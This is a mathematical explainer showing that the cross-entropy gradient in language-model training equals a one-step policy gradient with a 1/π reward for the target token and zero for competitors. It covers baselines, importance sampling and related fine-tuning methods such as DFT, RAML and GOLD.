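# Cross-entropy loss as an intrinsic reward: how next-token training suppresses competing tokens

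## Next-token prediction and policy gradients in brief

Developers train large language models to predict text by minimising cross-entropy loss. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is large when the token that actually came next had a low probability. In reinforcement learning, another branch of machine learning, a system tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that were rewarded. Algebraically, the change that cross-entropy training makes to a model is exactly the change that reinforcement learning would make if the correct token received a reward and every other token received none. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use this reinforcement learning description to examine what ordinary training does to the tokens that did not come next, and some also test different rewards.

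### From a context to a loss

Before a model sees any text, software cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. The tokens up to a given point form the context. For each context the model computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers, negative ones included, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax makes them so: it exponentiates each logit, which gives a positive number, and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results add to one. Writing $z_a$ for the logit of token $a$ in context $s$,

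$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the step with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because a constant added to all four cancels between numerator and denominator.

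The cross-entropy loss compares this distribution with the correct one. Its general form is a sum over the vocabulary, in which each token contributes minus its correct probability times the logarithm of its predicted probability. In next-token prediction the "correct" distribution is very blunt: it puts 1 on the token that actually came next in the training text and 0 on everything else. All the other terms therefore vanish, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, and what remains is

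$$L = -\log \pi(x \mid s),$$

where $x$ is the target token, the one that came next, and the logarithm is the natural one. The remaining tokens in the vocabulary are the competing tokens; many papers call them negative tokens. If "all" follows in the toy example, the loss is 0.82. If "that" follows, it is 2.53. A model that gave the target a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the target's probability shrinks towards nothing.

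Training averages this loss over many positions and computes its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Lowering $-\log \pi(x \mid s)$ is the same as raising $\log \pi(x \mid s)$. The second form is more convenient here because reinforcement learning researchers usually write their objectives as quantities to maximize.

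### Where the contexts come from

Suppose the model in the toy example would pick "the" after "So long and thanks for", but the training text continues with "all". The loss penalizes the model for giving "all" too little probability. The training procedure then discards the model's choice and uses "So long and thanks for all" as the context for the next position. This practice, called teacher forcing, makes training efficient because the software can process every position of a known text at once. But because every context comes from the training text, the model is never trained on the contexts that its own mistakes would produce.

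Developers use the same loss at two stages. In pre-training, a model starts with random parameters and learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and every position counts towards the loss. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), often called instruction tuning, the pre-trained model trains further on example responses to prompts, so that it learns to answer questions and follow instructions.

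Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists what changes between pre-training and SFT. SFT uses far less data, and about a million prompts can be enough for a strong model. The software masks the prompt, so only the response tokens contribute to the loss and the model does not learn to imitate users' questions. SFT also uses a lower learning rate, which sets the step size. For OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the peak learning rate was $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pre-training and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT, thirty times lower. The loss function does not change, so any algebraic fact about its gradient holds at both stages. The practical effects may still differ, since fine-tuning starts from a model whose distributions are already far from uniform.

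### One context, one token, one reward

Reinforcement learning uses different terms for the same objects. A policy assigns a probability to each available action in a given situation, and a reward is a number that scores the action taken. In general, the system takes many actions in a row, and each action changes the situation for the next. Much of the difficulty is working out which action deserves credit for a reward that arrives late.

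Work on language models often drops most of this. In the usual set-up that Lambert describes, a whole response counts as one action and receives one score, a single-step arrangement sometimes called a bandit problem. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) also treats the complete response as the unit when it compares the SFT gradient with the reinforcement learning gradient. *One-Token Rollout* (Ming, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shrink the episode to a single token. In both, the context is the situation and the model's next-token distribution $\pi$ is the policy. The model draws one token, that token receives one reward, and the episode ends.

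In this small world the thing to maximise is the expected reward: the reward of each token, weighted by the probability that the model draws it. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $r(a)$ for the reward of token $a$,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(a).$$

The rewards are fixed numbers, so when the parameters change, only the probabilities move. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla J = \sum_a r(a)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

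This is already a correct answer, but it is not yet an average over the model's own choices, because nothing in the sum weights the tokens by how often the model would pick them. A fact from elementary calculus repairs that. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, and multiplying both sides by $\pi$ gives

$$\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi.$$

Putting the right-hand side into the sum yields

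$$\nabla J = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\big].$$

This is the one-step policy gradient. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}$ stands for the average over tokens that the model itself would draw. The expression inside the brackets has two parts. The vector $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters so as to make token $a$ more likely, and the reward fixes how far to go and which way. A positive reward makes the sampled token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. With a reward of zero the whole term disappears, and that draw contributes nothing. (Practical algorithms usually subtract a baseline from the rewards first, which makes the estimates less noisy.)

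For a single token, sampling is optional because the softmax has already computed every probability, so the sum over the vocabulary can be computed directly. There are too many possible whole responses to list, so the method draws a few, scores them, and averages $r \nabla \log \pi$, which gives an unbiased estimate of the true gradient. Ronald Williams published this algorithm in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives it from the same line of calculus and compares it with the supervised update. Supervised learning steps along $\nabla \log \pi$ for the output in the data set, while REINFORCE uses an output that the model produced and multiplies the step by a reward. Davis and Recht write that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning "with the catch" that the model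 under training generates the outputs.

Data are on-policy when the current model generated them and off-policy when they came from anywhere else, such as human writers or another model. Lambert observes that people who work on preference tuning also count outputs from a somewhat earlier checkpoint of the same model as on-policy. Ordinary cross-entropy training is off-policy in both its contexts and its target tokens, since both come from a fixed text. The one-step policy gradient averages over tokens drawn from the model, but the context can come from anywhere. Ming and colleagues use this in their training method, which takes contexts from a fixed data set and draws only the candidate next tokens from the current model (strictly, from a slightly flattened version of its distribution).

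The derivation also assumed that the rewards do not depend on the parameters. A reward calculated from the model's own probabilities breaks this assumption unless a stop-gradient is applied to it. The stop-gradient, which Wu and colleagues write as $\mathrm{sg}(\cdot)$, keeps the current value of a quantity but treats it as a constant when differentiating. For example, the derivative of $x \cdot x$ at $x = 3$ is 6, but the derivative of $\mathrm{sg}(x) \cdot x$ is 3, because the first factor is held constant at 3.

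### A context with four possible tokens

For example, a model might have a vocabulary of only four tokens. In a given context, it gives the target token X a probability of 0.10 and the competing tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05. Since only differences between logits matter, we can set X's logit to zero and calculate the others from the probabilities.

| Token | Role | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Probability |
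|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | target | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A | competitor | 1.79 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| B | competitor | 0.92 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| C | competitor | −0.69 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The exponentials add to 10, and dividing each by 10 gives the last column. The loss is $-\log 0.10$, or about 2.30, which is worse than the 1.39 a model would get by giving each of the four tokens 0.25. This doesn't mean the model is bad, because A may well be the usual continuation of this context, and the training text may just have had a different token here.

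Two other measures describe the distribution as a whole. The first, entropy, measures how spread out it is, or how uncertain the next token is. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual formula, $H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which comes to 1.03 in the example. With four tokens, entropy ranges from zero, when one token has all the probability, to 1.39, when all are equally likely. A policy-gradient step can raise or lower entropy. According to *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), the change from an update on one sampled token is, to first order, the product of the training signal and a quantity that depends only on the token and the current distribution. In the example, a small step on the logits that rewards A, already the most likely token, would lower entropy, while the same step in favour of X would at first raise it because X starts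 out unlikely.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$. It is zero when the two are identical, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value. Maximising the log-probability of the data is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model's, and *NFT* (2025) uses this equivalence to compare supervised learning with the policy gradient. In the example, the data distribution at this position puts all its probability on X, so the divergence is $\log(1/0.10) \approx 2.30$, the same as the loss.

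The loss depends only on the probability of X. If A, B and C had 0.30 each, the entropy of the distribution would rise to 1.31, but the loss would still be 2.30. If training raises the probability of X from 0.10 to 0.20, the loss drops to 1.61 and the combined probability of A, B and C falls from 0.90 to 0.80. Training therefore makes the competing tokens less likely, even though no term in the loss refers to them.

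Wu and colleagues interpret cross-entropy as giving each competing token a reward of exactly zero, whereas reinforcement learning would often penalize it explicitly. In their account, the softmax suppresses competing tokens implicitly. Its probabilities must add to one, so a positive reward for the target token forces the probabilities of its competitors down.

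## Rewriting the loss gradient as an expected reward

The zero reward for competing tokens follows from rearranging the cross-entropy gradient, without changing its value, into the form of the one-step policy gradient. Wu and colleagues show each step of the calculation, which requires only the derivative of a logarithm and the definition of an average.

### The derivation

As before, $x$ is the target token, and $\pi(a)$ is short for $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Training moves the parameters along the gradient of $\log \pi(x)$. By the rule for differentiating a logarithm,

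$$\nabla \log \pi(x) = \frac{1}{\pi(x)}\, \nabla \pi(x).$$

The inverse-probability weight $1/\pi(x)$ enters at this first step, and it enters because the objective is a logarithm. So far only the target appears. An indicator $\mathbb{1}(a = x)$, which equals 1 when token $a$ is the target and 0 otherwise, brings in the rest of the vocabulary:

$$\frac{1}{\pi(x)}\, \nabla \pi(x) = \frac{1}{\pi(x)} \sum_a \mathbb{1}(a = x)\, \nabla \pi(a) = \sum_a \frac{\mathbb{1}(a = x)}{\pi(a)}\, \nabla \pi(a).$$

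The sum runs over tens of thousands of tokens, but its value stays the same because every term except the target's is zero. For the same reason, the weight can move inside the sum and become $1/\pi(a)$, where it only matters when $a$ is $x$.

An average over the policy needs a factor $\pi(a)$ in front of each term. The identity $\nabla \pi(a) = \pi(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a)$, which also produced the policy gradient, supplies it:

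$$\nabla \log \pi(x) = \sum_a \pi(a) \left[ \frac{\mathbb{1}(a = x)}{\pi(a)}\, \nabla \log \pi(a) \right] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\!\left[ \frac{\mathbb{1}(a = x)}{\pi(a)}\, \nabla \log \pi(a) \right].$$

The one-step policy gradient is $\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a)\,]$. The two expressions match if the reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{CE}}(a) = \mathrm{sg}\!\left( \frac{\mathbb{1}(a = x)}{\pi(a)} \right),$$

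where the stop-gradient holds the fraction at its current value. Wu and colleagues call this the intrinsic reward function of cross-entropy. The derivation divides by $\pi(a)$, so no token may have a probability of exactly zero, and a softmax over finite logits never produces one.

In the four-token example, the target X has a probability of 0.10, so its reward is 10. Tokens A, B and C have a reward of 0, whatever their probabilities. If we drew a thousand tokens from this distribution, about a hundred would be X, each contributing $10 \nabla \log \pi(X)$, and the other nine hundred would contribute nothing. The average over all thousand draws is $\nabla \log \pi(X)$, which is the cross-entropy step.

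Sampling would be a poor substitute for the exact sum. The reward has a variance of $1/\pi(x) - 1$, which is 9 in the example and 999 for a target with probability 0.001. Eight draws would miss X 43% of the time and the rarer target more than 99% of the time.

### The same weight from importance sampling

*On the Generalization of SFT*, the paper that proposed Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), reaches the same expression by another route. Importance sampling is a standard way to compute an average over one distribution from samples of another. If the samples come from $Q$ but the average should be over $P$, each sample counts with a weight of $P(a)/Q(a)$:

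$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim P}[f(a)] = \sum_a Q(a)\, \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}\, f(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim Q}\!\left[ \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}\, f(a) \right].$$

*On the Generalization of SFT* takes $P$ to be the data distribution, which puts all probability on the demonstrated output, and $Q$ to be the policy. With $f(a) = \nabla \log \pi(a)$, the weight is $\mathbb{1}(a = x)/\pi(a)$, which gives the formula above. This derivation never differentiates a logarithm. The factor $1/\pi$ arises because the token is always X in the text, but the model would sample X only one time in ten, so each sampled X has to count ten times.

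As that explanation predicts, the inverse-probability factor disappears when the model generates its own training data. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) analyses a procedure in which a model produces solutions to planning problems, a checker keeps the valid ones, and the model trains on those with the ordinary supervised loss. The gradient equals that of REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for a valid solution and 0 for an invalid one, up to a positive constant (the fraction of solutions that passed). Importance weights appear only when some of the solutions come from another source.

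The two derivations group the factors of the same product differently. Wu and colleagues treat the whole fraction as the reward, while *On the Generalization of SFT* treats the indicator as the reward and $1/\pi$ as a separate weight that biases it. The arithmetic is the same, but in the second description the reward of 1 looks reasonable and the weight looks like a distortion, which suggests cancelling the weight. DFT does this by multiplying the loss by $\pi$.

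Importance sampling also gives the implied reward when the training target is spread over several tokens. *SNCE* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trains image generators that predict coded image patches the way a language model predicts words. Several codes can stand for nearly identical patches, so its loss spreads the target over similar codes with a distribution $q$, and the implied reward becomes $q(a)/\pi(a)$. If $q$ gave X 0.8 and A 0.2 in the four-token example, the reward would be 8 for X and 0.33 for A. On ImageNet pictures with a vocabulary of 131,072 codes, the softer target improved the FID score, an image-quality measure where lower is better, from 5.44 to 3.42 after 300 passes through the data.

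### Equal gradients, different objectives

It is tempting to conclude that cross-entropy training maximises the expected value of this reward. It cannot, because that expected value never changes:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, \frac{\mathbb{1}(a = x)}{\pi(a)} = \pi(x) \cdot \frac{1}{\pi(x)} = 1.$$

A model that gives the target a probability of 0.001 has an expected reward of 1, and so does a model that gives it 0.999. The gradient of a constant is zero, and the product rule shows how the zero arises:

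$$\nabla\!\left( \pi(x) \cdot \frac{1}{\pi(x)} \right) = \frac{\nabla \pi(x)}{\pi(x)} - \pi(x)\, \frac{\nabla \pi(x)}{\pi(x)^2} = 0.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy gradient. The second comes from the change in the reward and cancels the first exactly. The stop-gradient removes the second term. Without the stop-gradient, the rewritten objective would have zero gradient and the model would learn nothing from it. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, call the expression a gradient surrogate, meaning that it has the right gradient at the current parameters but is not the quantity that training improves.

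With the reward frozen at 10, the model in the example has an ordinary reinforcement learning objective, which is to maximise $10\,\pi(X)$. The slope of this objective matches the cross-entropy slope only when $\pi(X)$ is 0.10. If one update raises $\pi(X)$ to 0.12, the reward for X drops to 8.33, so the next update has a slightly different objective. When $\pi(X)$ reaches 0.99, the reward is 1.01. In most reinforcement learning, the task fixes the reward function while the policy changes, but here the reward depends on the policy, so each reward function is used for only one step. The expected reward stays at 1 while the loss falls.

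*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on classification tasks, derives exact update rules for a simple model with one weight vector per output token. The supervised step changes the vector of token $a$ in proportion to $\mathbb{1}(a = x) - \pi(a)$. The reward-based step changes it in proportion to $\pi(a)\,(R(a) - \bar R)$, where $\bar R$ is the expected reward. Both rules give the same values in the four-token example, where $\bar R$ is 1, as it must be. For X, the reward-based rule gives $0.10 \times (10 - 1) = 0.90$, and the supervised rule gives $1 - 0.10 = 0.90$. For A, they give $0.60 \times (0 - 1) = -0.60$ and $0 - 0.60 = -0.60$. Both rules give −0.25 for B and −0.05 for C.

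A closely related proper objective uses the indicator reward alone, which is 1 for the target and 0 for anything else. Its expected value is $\pi(x)$, and cross-entropy training maximises the logarithm of that. Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) noticed this relation in *From Language to Programs*, using a system that turned instructions into small programs and gave a program a reward of 1 if it produced the right final state. The expected reward on one example equalled the likelihood of the right outcome, so reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood differed only in how they combined examples. Reinforcement learning maximised the sum of these probabilities, while maximum likelihood maximised their product, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms.

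The weight $1/\pi$ puts more emphasis on contexts where the model gives the target a low probability. Take two contexts whose targets have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.50. Raising either one by 0.05 adds the same amount to the sum of probabilities. The sum of logarithms rises by 0.41 in the first case and by 0.10 in the second, so cross-entropy loss falls much more when the improvement is in the context where the model was doing badly. Within a single context, the weight lengthens the step without changing its direction.

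Work from 2026 takes the logarithm back into reinforcement learning. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to tasks on which many different attempts can succeed, and proves that the gradient of the log success probability is the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the successful attempts alone. In next-token prediction the only successful attempt is the target token, so the average runs over identical copies of $x$ and gives back the cross-entropy gradient. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a related decomposition. With $q$ for the success probability and pass@$k$ for the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds,

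$$\nabla \log q = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla\, \text{pass@}k.$$

Since pass@$k$ equals $1 - (1-q)^k$, its derivative with respect to $q$ is $k(1-q)^{k-1}$. The factors of $k$ cancel, so the total weight on $\nabla q$ is $1 + (1-q) + (1-q)^2 + \dots = 1/q$. For X in the example, this is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Maximising the plain expected reward keeps only the first term, the chance of getting the target in one try. Cross-entropy also rewards the chance of getting it in two tries, three tries and so on, and these later terms contribute most when the target is unlikely.

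### Sampled tokens in borrowed contexts

*On the Generalization of SFT* presents an interpretation of SFT as an on-policy gradient method, but "solely as a theoretical lens". This caution is needed because the token-level identity averages over tokens drawn from the model, while the preceding context still comes from the training text. As Li, He and colleagues write, "an on-policy action expectation does not imply on-policy trajectories."

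If the model samples "the" where the text has "all", reinforcement learning over whole responses would continue from there, and the reward might depend on how well the sentence ended. Under the identity, the episode ends at "the" with a reward of zero. The implied reward therefore never credits a recovery from an unusual word or penalizes a word for trouble it causes ten words later. Rewriting the gradient does not remove the mismatch that teacher forcing creates.

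*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the token as sampled from the data rather than from the policy. In its account, the demonstrated response is the only one that occurs, its reward is always 1, and the baseline is zero. The gradient is the same, but no inverse probability appears. Because the reward changes with the assumed source of the samples, it reflects how the training is described as much as the training itself.

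### One token or a whole response

The identity also holds when the "action" is a complete response $y$ to a prompt. The target is the demonstrated response, and the implied reward is $1/\pi(y)$ for reproducing it word for word and zero for any other response. *On the Generalization of SFT* derives this version first.

How often the model would receive the reward depends on the probability of the response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives every token of a 100-token demonstration a probability of 0.9, it would reproduce the whole text about once in 38,000 attempts, and the reward for doing so would be about 38,000. At 0.5 per token, the probability is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, so in practice the model would never receive the reward.

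But the two versions describe the same update. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ is the sum of the token-level gradients. Suppose a demonstration has two tokens, with probabilities 0.10 and 0.50. At the token level, the rewards are 10 and 2, received with those probabilities. At the response level, the reward is 20, received with probability 0.05. Reward times probability is 1 in each case, so both versions give the same step.

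*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole-response form to diagnose two faults in SFT. The first is that only one path is rewarded, so a correct answer in other words gets no reward. This follows directly from the indicator. The second is that the weight $1/\pi$ grows without limit as the demonstration becomes less likely, which the paper says makes gradients explode. Exploding gradients do not follow from the identity, because the size of the weight depends on whether one counts in tokens or in responses, and the gradient does not. Li, He and colleagues point out that the probability of drawing the target cancels the weight in the average, and that the effect of one prediction on the logits stays bounded. In the substitution above, every coefficient lay between −1 and 1, although the reward was 10.

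Unlikely targets receive larger updates than likely ones, which may well cause harm in practice, but only experiments can show whether it does. The choice between the token and the whole response as the unit starts to matter once someone alters the reward. When *On the Generalization of SFT* tried to cancel the weight with the probability of the whole response, the probabilities were so small that the loss carried almost no information, so DFT works token by token.

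### Earlier links between likelihood and reward

The DFT paper appeared in August 2025, but attempts to combine maximum likelihood and reinforcement learning for text go back about a decade. In *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016), Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues wanted to train on a task score without the computation that reinforcement learning requires. They showed that the best policy for a regularised expected reward gives each output a probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled reward. They used the number of edits between an output and the correct one as a penalty, sampled outputs from the resulting distribution, and trained on these samples, including near misses, with the ordinary likelihood loss. The method improved speech recognition and machine translation over plain maximum likelihood.

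*Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction* (Tan, Hu and colleagues, 2018) places this method in one framework with maximum likelihood and a form of policy gradient. The framework alternates between building an auxiliary distribution that favours high-reward outputs and training the model on samples from it. Maximum likelihood is the special case in which an exact match with the training example earns a reward of 1 and any other output earns minus infinity.

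Tan and colleagues' minus infinity is consistent with the zero in Wu and colleagues' account because the reward enters at a different point. Tan and colleagues pass it through an exponential to get sampling probabilities. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so outputs that fail to match are never sampled and never affect the model. Replacing the 1 with any other finite number would give the same result.

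| Account | Source of the sampled output | Reward for the target | Reward for anything else | Place of the factor $1/\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | the policy | $1/\pi$ | 0 | inside the reward |
| *On the Generalization of SFT* | the policy | 1 | 0 | a separate importance weight |
| *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* | the demonstrations | 1 | never sampled | absent |
| Tan and colleagues | an auxiliary distribution | 1, or any finite number | minus infinity | absent |

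*Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Richard Pang and He He, 2020) came closer to the later work with a training method called GOLD. GOLD starts from a model already trained with maximum likelihood, then applies a policy gradient to the demonstrations, weighting each token by the model's own probability for it. If the reward is 1 and the weights are up to date, the update for a target token is $\pi(x)\, \nabla \log \pi(x) = \nabla \pi(x)$, which is also the DFT update. However, GOLD used rewards from a second copy of the model, refreshed the weights only periodically and kept them above a small minimum.

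*Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) lists the approximations behind GOLD's weights, including the assumption that the demonstrators chose uniformly among possible tokens. In its comparison, GOLD produced the most repetitive and least diverse text of the methods tested. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) objects to the same assumption and argues that earlier work had connected SFT and reinforcement learning through weights without stating an exact equivalence between their gradients. This seems too strong as a claim about algebra, because Guu and colleagues had already written both gradients in one formula and shown that the likelihood version divides by the total probability of the rewarded outputs. When only one output earns a reward, that division is the factor $1/\pi$. The 2025 paper added the interpretation of this factor as a flaw in SFT's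 reward.

Ming and colleagues followed in September 2025 with the one-token episode. Wu and colleagues combined the two in December. They applied the one-token episode to pre-training, wrote out the implied reward with its stop-gradient, and called it "intrinsic".

### Other intrinsic and implicit rewards

In reinforcement learning, the term "intrinsic reward" already usually refers to a curiosity bonus, which an agent gets for reaching situations it has rarely seen or predicted badly. The bonus keeps the agent exploring when the task itself offers few rewards. The software actually computes this number, and the agent learns to collect it. The cross-entropy reward looks similar because $1/\pi(x)$ is also large when the model assigned the token a low probability. But a curious agent gets its bonus by seeking out surprises, whereas under the cross-entropy reading a language model gets no reward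 for drawing an improbable token unless the training text happens to contain it.

"Implicit reward" is no safer. *On the Generalization of SFT* and Gan and colleagues both use the word "implicit" for the reward inside the supervised gradient. Most readers will know the phrase from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. DPO needs no separate reward model because the policy itself defines one. The implicit reward of a response $y$ is

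$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

up to a term that depends only on the prompt, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ is a constant. If training doubles the probability of a response, its DPO reward goes up by $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\,\beta$. The cross-entropy reward for a target moves the other way and halves when the target's probability doubles. DPO's reward also scores any response at all, including those that no one has ranked, while the cross-entropy reward exists only where a training text supplies a target.

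Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function under which an agent's observed actions would be good choices. They can apply it to a trained language model to estimate what its outputs seem to favour, but many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so the result is a hypothesis. The cross-entropy reward can instead be derived directly from the loss before training starts, and it is the same for every model that gives the target the same probability. It describes how one training example pushes one prediction, and it is not evidence that the finished model pursues a reward.

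## Why wrong tokens get a reward of zero, and what zero means

At each position, the training text supplies one next token, and the cross-entropy loss contains no other information about which tokens would have been acceptable. The indicator in the implied reward is therefore 1 for that token and 0 for the rest of the vocabulary. If the text reads "The film was excellent", then after "The film was", the near-synonym "superb" and the irrelevant "seventeen" both get a reward of zero. The loss has no term that would give "superb" partial credit. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, point out that an observed token is rarely the only valid continuation, because most prompts allow several phrasings and several correct lines of reasoning.

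Training pushes down the logits of wrong tokens even though their reward is zero. Wu and colleagues, who derive this zero reward, also describe cross-entropy as "uniformly suppressing all negative tokens". The two descriptions are compatible because adding the same constant to every token's reward doesn't change the update.

### Moving the zero

Take any number $b$ and subtract it from the reward of every token in one context. The policy gradient then changes by $b$ times the average of $\nabla \log \pi$, which is

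$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\, b\, \nabla \log \pi(a) \,\big] = b \sum_a \pi(a)\, \frac{\nabla \pi(a)}{\pi(a)} = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities add to one whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add to zero. $b$ is the baseline that practical reinforcement learning algorithms subtract. It can differ between contexts, but within a context it has to be the same for every token. Otherwise it cannot be factored out of the sum and can bias the gradient, according to *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017). The proof also requires averaging over tokens drawn from the policy itself.

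The usual choice of baseline is the average reward, which for cross-entropy is always 1. A token's reward minus this average is its advantage:

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{\pi(x)} - 1 \quad \text{for the target}, \qquad A(a) = -1 \quad \text{for every competing token}.$$

The push on each logit is the token's probability times its advantage, as in the reward-based update rule for the simple classification model above. The table applies this to the four-token example with three versions of the rewards.

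| Token | Probability | Reward | Reward minus 1 | Reward minus 10 | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (target) | 0.10 | 10 | 9 | 0 | +0.90 |
| A | 0.60 | 0 | −1 | −10 | −0.60 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | −1 | −10 | −0.25 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | −1 | −10 | −0.05 |

All three versions give the ordinary cross-entropy step on the logits, shown in the last column. In the first, X gets a reward of 10, and the softmax normalisation lowers the competitors' logits. In the second, each competitor gets the same penalty of one per draw, but the model would draw A twelve times as often as C, so A's logit is pushed down twelve times as much. In the third, the target gets a reward of zero and each competitor gets a penalty of ten. The same training step can therefore be described as rewarding only the right token or as punishing only the wrong ones.

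In their work on token reweighting, Li and colleagues use this argument to conclude that the signs of token coefficients are "not an invariant distinction" between SFT and entropy minimisation. Minimising entropy gives some tokens positive coefficients and others negative ones. SFT seems to have only a single positive coefficient, on the demonstrated token, but subtracting a constant puts signed coefficients on the whole vocabulary there too.

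The same caution applies to Wu and colleagues' contrast with reinforcement learning, where they write that training often penalizes negative actions explicitly. Designers do sometimes assign a negative reward. In a common set-up for reasoning tasks, however, a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one earns 1, and the wrong answer's value becomes negative only when the algorithm subtracts the average reward for a group of attempts. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer counts 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. That penalty comes from subtracting a baseline, as does the −1 above.

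Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the policy gradient is the covariance between the reward and $\nabla \log \pi$, and that adding a constant to either quantity does not change their covariance. They also show that this invariance can fail in large reinforcement learning systems. These systems often generate responses with a slightly different policy from the one in training and correct for the mismatch with importance weights, which they cap to keep a few samples from dominating. With capped weights, the average of the weighted $\nabla \log \pi$ is generally no longer zero, so adding a constant to all rewards changes the expected update. Cross-entropy training avoids this problem because it computes the sum over the vocabulary directly, without capped weights.

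### The same reward for every competing token

A designer might still want to replace the zero with something harsher, and leave the target's reward at $1/\pi(x)$. Suppose every competing token gets the same reward $c$. Subtracting $c$ from all rewards brings the competitors back to zero and leaves the target with $1/\pi(x) - c$, so the gradient becomes

$$\pi(x) \left( \frac{1}{\pi(x)} - c \right) \nabla \log \pi(x) = \big(1 - c\,\pi(x)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(x).$$

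This is the cross-entropy step multiplied by a number. In the example, a penalty of $c = -1$ makes the step 10% longer, and every logit still moves in the same proportion to the others. The same penalty lengthens the step by 0.1% for a target with probability 0.001 and almost doubles it for one with probability 0.99. A uniform penalty therefore changes the step most where the model already predicts the target well, which is probably not what the designer intended. Positive values of $c$ shorten the step. At $c = 9$ the step is a tenth of its original length, which matches the DFT update for this context, and at $c = 10$ all four tokens get the same reward and training stops.

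In *What Should SFT Learn?*, Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026) prove the identity behind this result: the gradients $\nabla \log \pi(a)$ of the competing tokens, weighted by their probabilities, sum to the negative of the target's own weighted gradient. They need this identity for a method that gives demonstrated tokens different rewards. A frozen copy of the model predicts each demonstrated token with and without the problem statement, and the token's reward is the fraction of its surprisal (the negative log of its probability) that the problem statement removes. Every other token gets zero. The method then computes the distribution that best balances expected reward against KL divergence from the current model, and trains the model towards it.

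The computed distribution multiplies the target's probability by some factor and rescales all the probabilities to add to one. With a factor of 11, the probabilities in the example would go from 0.10, 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.55, 0.30, 0.125 and 0.025. Each competitor loses half its probability, so the ratios between them stay the same. Gu and colleagues show that the gradient is then the cross-entropy gradient times a single weight, here 0.5. They report better results than standard SFT in mathematics and programming, so the step size at each position can evidently matter. But a reward that treats all competitors alike always scales the cross-entropy updates for "superb" and "seventeen" by the same factor.

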